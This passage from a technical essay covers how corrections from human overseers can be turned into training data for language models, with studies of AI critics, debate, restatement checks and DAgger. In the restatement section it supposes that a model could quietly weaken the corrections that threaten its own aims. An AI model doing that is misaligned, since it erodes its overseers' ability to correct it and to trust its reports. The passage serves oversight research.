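The idea of AI-written comments predates these experiments. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to point out flaws in summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even though their own answers were harder to criticise. The models also seemed to recognise flaws they did not mention, which limits how much people can rely on a model's self-criticism.

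McAleese and colleagues then trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that comments on code. It caught more bugs than experienced contractors who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review, but it also reported more bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who started from its comments were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent bugs. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own, so the critic largely determined which faults they considered. The researchers assumed that better bug reports would help train a better model, but they did not train one to test this.

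The more recent *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) shows that the form of the help matters. People and an AI system checked 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. The AI system was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. Sending people the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, and taking their majority view, raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Also showing them the web pages and quotations the AI had found raised it to 91.3%.

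Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict alongside quotations led them to follow the AI when it was wrong. Once the raters had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the reasoning, verdict and confidence together made them less accurate. A developer would therefore have to keep retesting whatever help overseers receive.

Debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers, has mixed results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), it raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 from 63.2% to 70.1%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used unfamiliar scientific topics and chose judges so that about half began with a false belief. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a real improvement but not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Hearing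 a single AI adviser argue for one side did not help. Among AI judges, debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation from coding and logic problems, where a critic helped a weaker AI judge in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single independent critique, with no further exchange, gave most of the benefit. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could easily test both conditions before relying on a critic.

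### The restatement dilemma

For an overseer who does have a good correction, there remains a choice between training on the overseer's words and letting the model restate them. Both options look bad, for the following reasons:

1. The overseer's wording is very unlikely under the model.
2. Training must use either that wording or the model's restatement of it.
3. If training uses the overseer's wording, the model may not learn the correction.
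4. If training uses a restatement, the model chooses what to keep.
5. The model made the original error, so it may leave out the very part it needs.
6. The overseer therefore risks either a correction that the model doesn't learn or one that the model has altered.

Premise 1 is often false for a minimal edit, which keeps most of the model's own text. Premise 3 is true of online RL, which never samples the overseer's sentence, but SFT can make almost any text more likely. The drawbacks of SFT are forgetting and copied mannerisms. This side of the dilemma is therefore a tradeoff, and it may be worth making for a short, important correction.

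Premise 2 leaves out self-distillation, which uses neither text as a target. But the copy of the model that sees the correction still has to interpret it. If the copy ignores the comment "reduced, not cured", it gives "cures" nearly the same probability as before, and training changes little. This failure is harder to notice than a bad restatement because the overseer has no new sentence to read. A developer would have to inspect the token advantages instead.

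Premises 4 and 5 are the strongest. They don't require the model to resist correction, because a vague sentence is easier for it to produce than an accurate one. But a model whose aims conflicted with its overseer's could use restatement to weaken the corrections that threatened those aims.

An average retention rate could hide the loss of every correction on one topic. Suppose an overseer writes 1,000 corrections, 100 of them about drug doses. A model that drops 10% of the corrections at random still learns about doses from about 90 of them. A model that drops every dose correction and keeps the rest has the same 90% retention rate but learns nothing about doses.

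### Checking what survives

A separate checker can search the restatement for each point on the overseer's checklist, so that the model being corrected doesn't make the final decision. But the checker has to be reliable, and one AI judge missed many altered claims even with a checklist.

Adding more AI checkers may help less than it seems to. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of scientific papers and found that AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for human reviewers. The criticisms that only AI reviewers raised were still useful, since 81.8% of them were correct. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that in a trial of AI reviews at a computer science conference, 49.4% of survey respondents thought the AI had missed points a human would probably have caught.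 At least one checker should therefore be a person or come from a different model family.

Alternatively, the overseer can approve the restatement before training. An overseer can compare "The drug is an effective treatment for migraine" with the original correction in seconds, and can easily see what was lost if they know what to look for. For a long report, approval takes longer and encourages the over-reliance that Jain and colleagues observed. Their results suggest showing the overseer the relevant source passages but not the model's opinion of its own restatement.

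If approving everything would take too long, the overseer can read a random sample. If none of 60 sampled restatements has lost a point, the overseer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all the restatements have. The overseer should sample each kind of correction separately, because a single sample could easily miss the dose corrections.

These checks all depend on the overseer or checker knowing what a correct answer should contain. If neither knows this, approving a restatement is no more reliable than approving the original answer.

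### A worked pipeline

To combine these methods, a developer could start by logging, for every correction, the model version, the prompt, the draft, the overseer's text and the points that must be kept. The log would also include the log-probabilities of the draft and the correction under the current model, and the most surprising tokens. The developer would then sample 100 new answers to the same prompt and count how many already make the overseer's point.

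These records help to sort the corrections:

| What the log shows | Probable kind | How to train |
|---|---|---|
| A few surprising tokens in familiar text | Minimal edit | SFT on the edit, or a preference pair with an anchor |
| An unlikely text whose point is common in the samples | Wording | Reward the model's own answers that make the point |
| A point that is rare in the samples, but that the model can use once it sees it | Reasoning | Checked restatement or self-distillation |
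| A point that is absent even when the model is asked about it directly | Knowledge | Put the source in the prompt, or train with known facts as an anchor and test for invented ones |
| A correction the overseer isn't sure about | Disputed | Hold it back for a second opinion, then use a comparison or comment |

Suppose the neurologist supplies the full rewrite of the migraine summary. The model assigns the draft a log-probability of −30 and the rewrite −75, which makes the rewrite six standard deviations more surprising than the model's usual text. But 20 of the 100 samples already report fewer migraine days, so the model can make the point, though not reliably. The developer therefore classifies the rewrite as a wording correction and uses "reduced, not cured" as the standard for rewarding the model's own answers. At a 20% rate, about 83% of groups of eight samples will contain at least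 one answer to reward.

After training, the developer needs to test the model on new trials, because a lower loss or a better score on the training prompts doesn't show what it learned. Some of these should be trials in which the treatment did cure patients. Otherwise, a model that had learned to play down every result would pass. The figures below are illustrative counts out of 100 summaries of each kind.

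| Result on new prompts | Before training | Learned the point | Learned only to hedge | Learned only the phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls a partial benefit a cure | 40 | 8 | 8 | 38 |
| Calls a real cure a partial benefit | 3 | 4 | 45 | 3 |
| Uses the overseer's characteristic phrases | 0 | 1 | 2 | 60 |

Only the model in the third column has learned the correction. The developer should also rerun tests of older skills and of factual accuracy on unrelated subjects to catch side effects of training. If the point of a correction hasn't transferred, the developer can check the log to see which kind of correction failed and which route it took.

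### Collecting corrections again

A fixed set of corrections becomes less useful as the model changes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) studies this problem in tasks such as steering a car in a video game. A learner that trains only on an expert's driving never sees how to recover after leaving the expert's path, so one mistake leads to unfamiliar situations and more mistakes. If the learner errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations an expert meets, its expected total loss over $T$ steps can exceed the expert's by as much as $T^2\epsilon$.

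Their remedy, Dataset Aggregation (DAgger), repeats four steps:

1. The current learner acts, sometimes with the expert taking over.
2. The expert labels every situation that came up with the action it would have taken.
3. The new labels join all the earlier ones.
4. The learner trains on the whole collection.

The bound then grows with $uT\epsilon$, plus a constant. Here $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in situations the learners themselves reached, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards. With 50 steps, an error rate of 1% and $u$ equal to 1, the main term falls from 25 to 0.5.

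For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. An overseer who corrects drafts from an earlier version of the model is labelling situations the current model may no longer reach, and leaving the current model's new mistakes uncorrected.

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to models that fix software bugs over many turns. At each turn, either the student or a larger teacher was chosen at random to act, and the teacher acted less often as training went on. The teacher also supplied the action it would have taken at every turn, and the student trained on that text with ordinary SFT. Students with 4 and 8 billion parameters solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. The best alternative, on-policy distillation, reached 23.4% and 26.2%.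 So a teacher's own words can work well as targets when they respond to the student's situation. But the teacher came from the same model family as the students, so its wording was probably closer to their own than a human overseer's would be.

The method in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) requires less from the expert. The student starts the task, and the expert takes over at a random point and finishes it. Software tests can then check the completed work, and only successful runs enter the training set. Compared with imitating complete expert runs, this gave a relative improvement of 14% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 13% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

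They trained only on the expert's part, because earlier work had found that training on a model's own text can destabilise these agents. They also discarded whole runs that contained loops, such as reading the same file over and over. In the mathematics experiments with InT, by contrast, leaving out the student's text before the mistake made the results worse. Whether to train on the student's text before the correction probably depends on how good that text is.

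A human overseer can't label every turn of every run, so a developer has to decide when to ask for new corrections, and the log can help. If the migraine draft's log-probability has dropped from −30 to −60 under the current model, the model has largely stopped writing it, and training against it further would do little. The prompt is still worth keeping as a test in case the error returns. The overseer's time is better spent on fresh answers, especially to the kinds of prompt the model still got wrong in the last round of tests.
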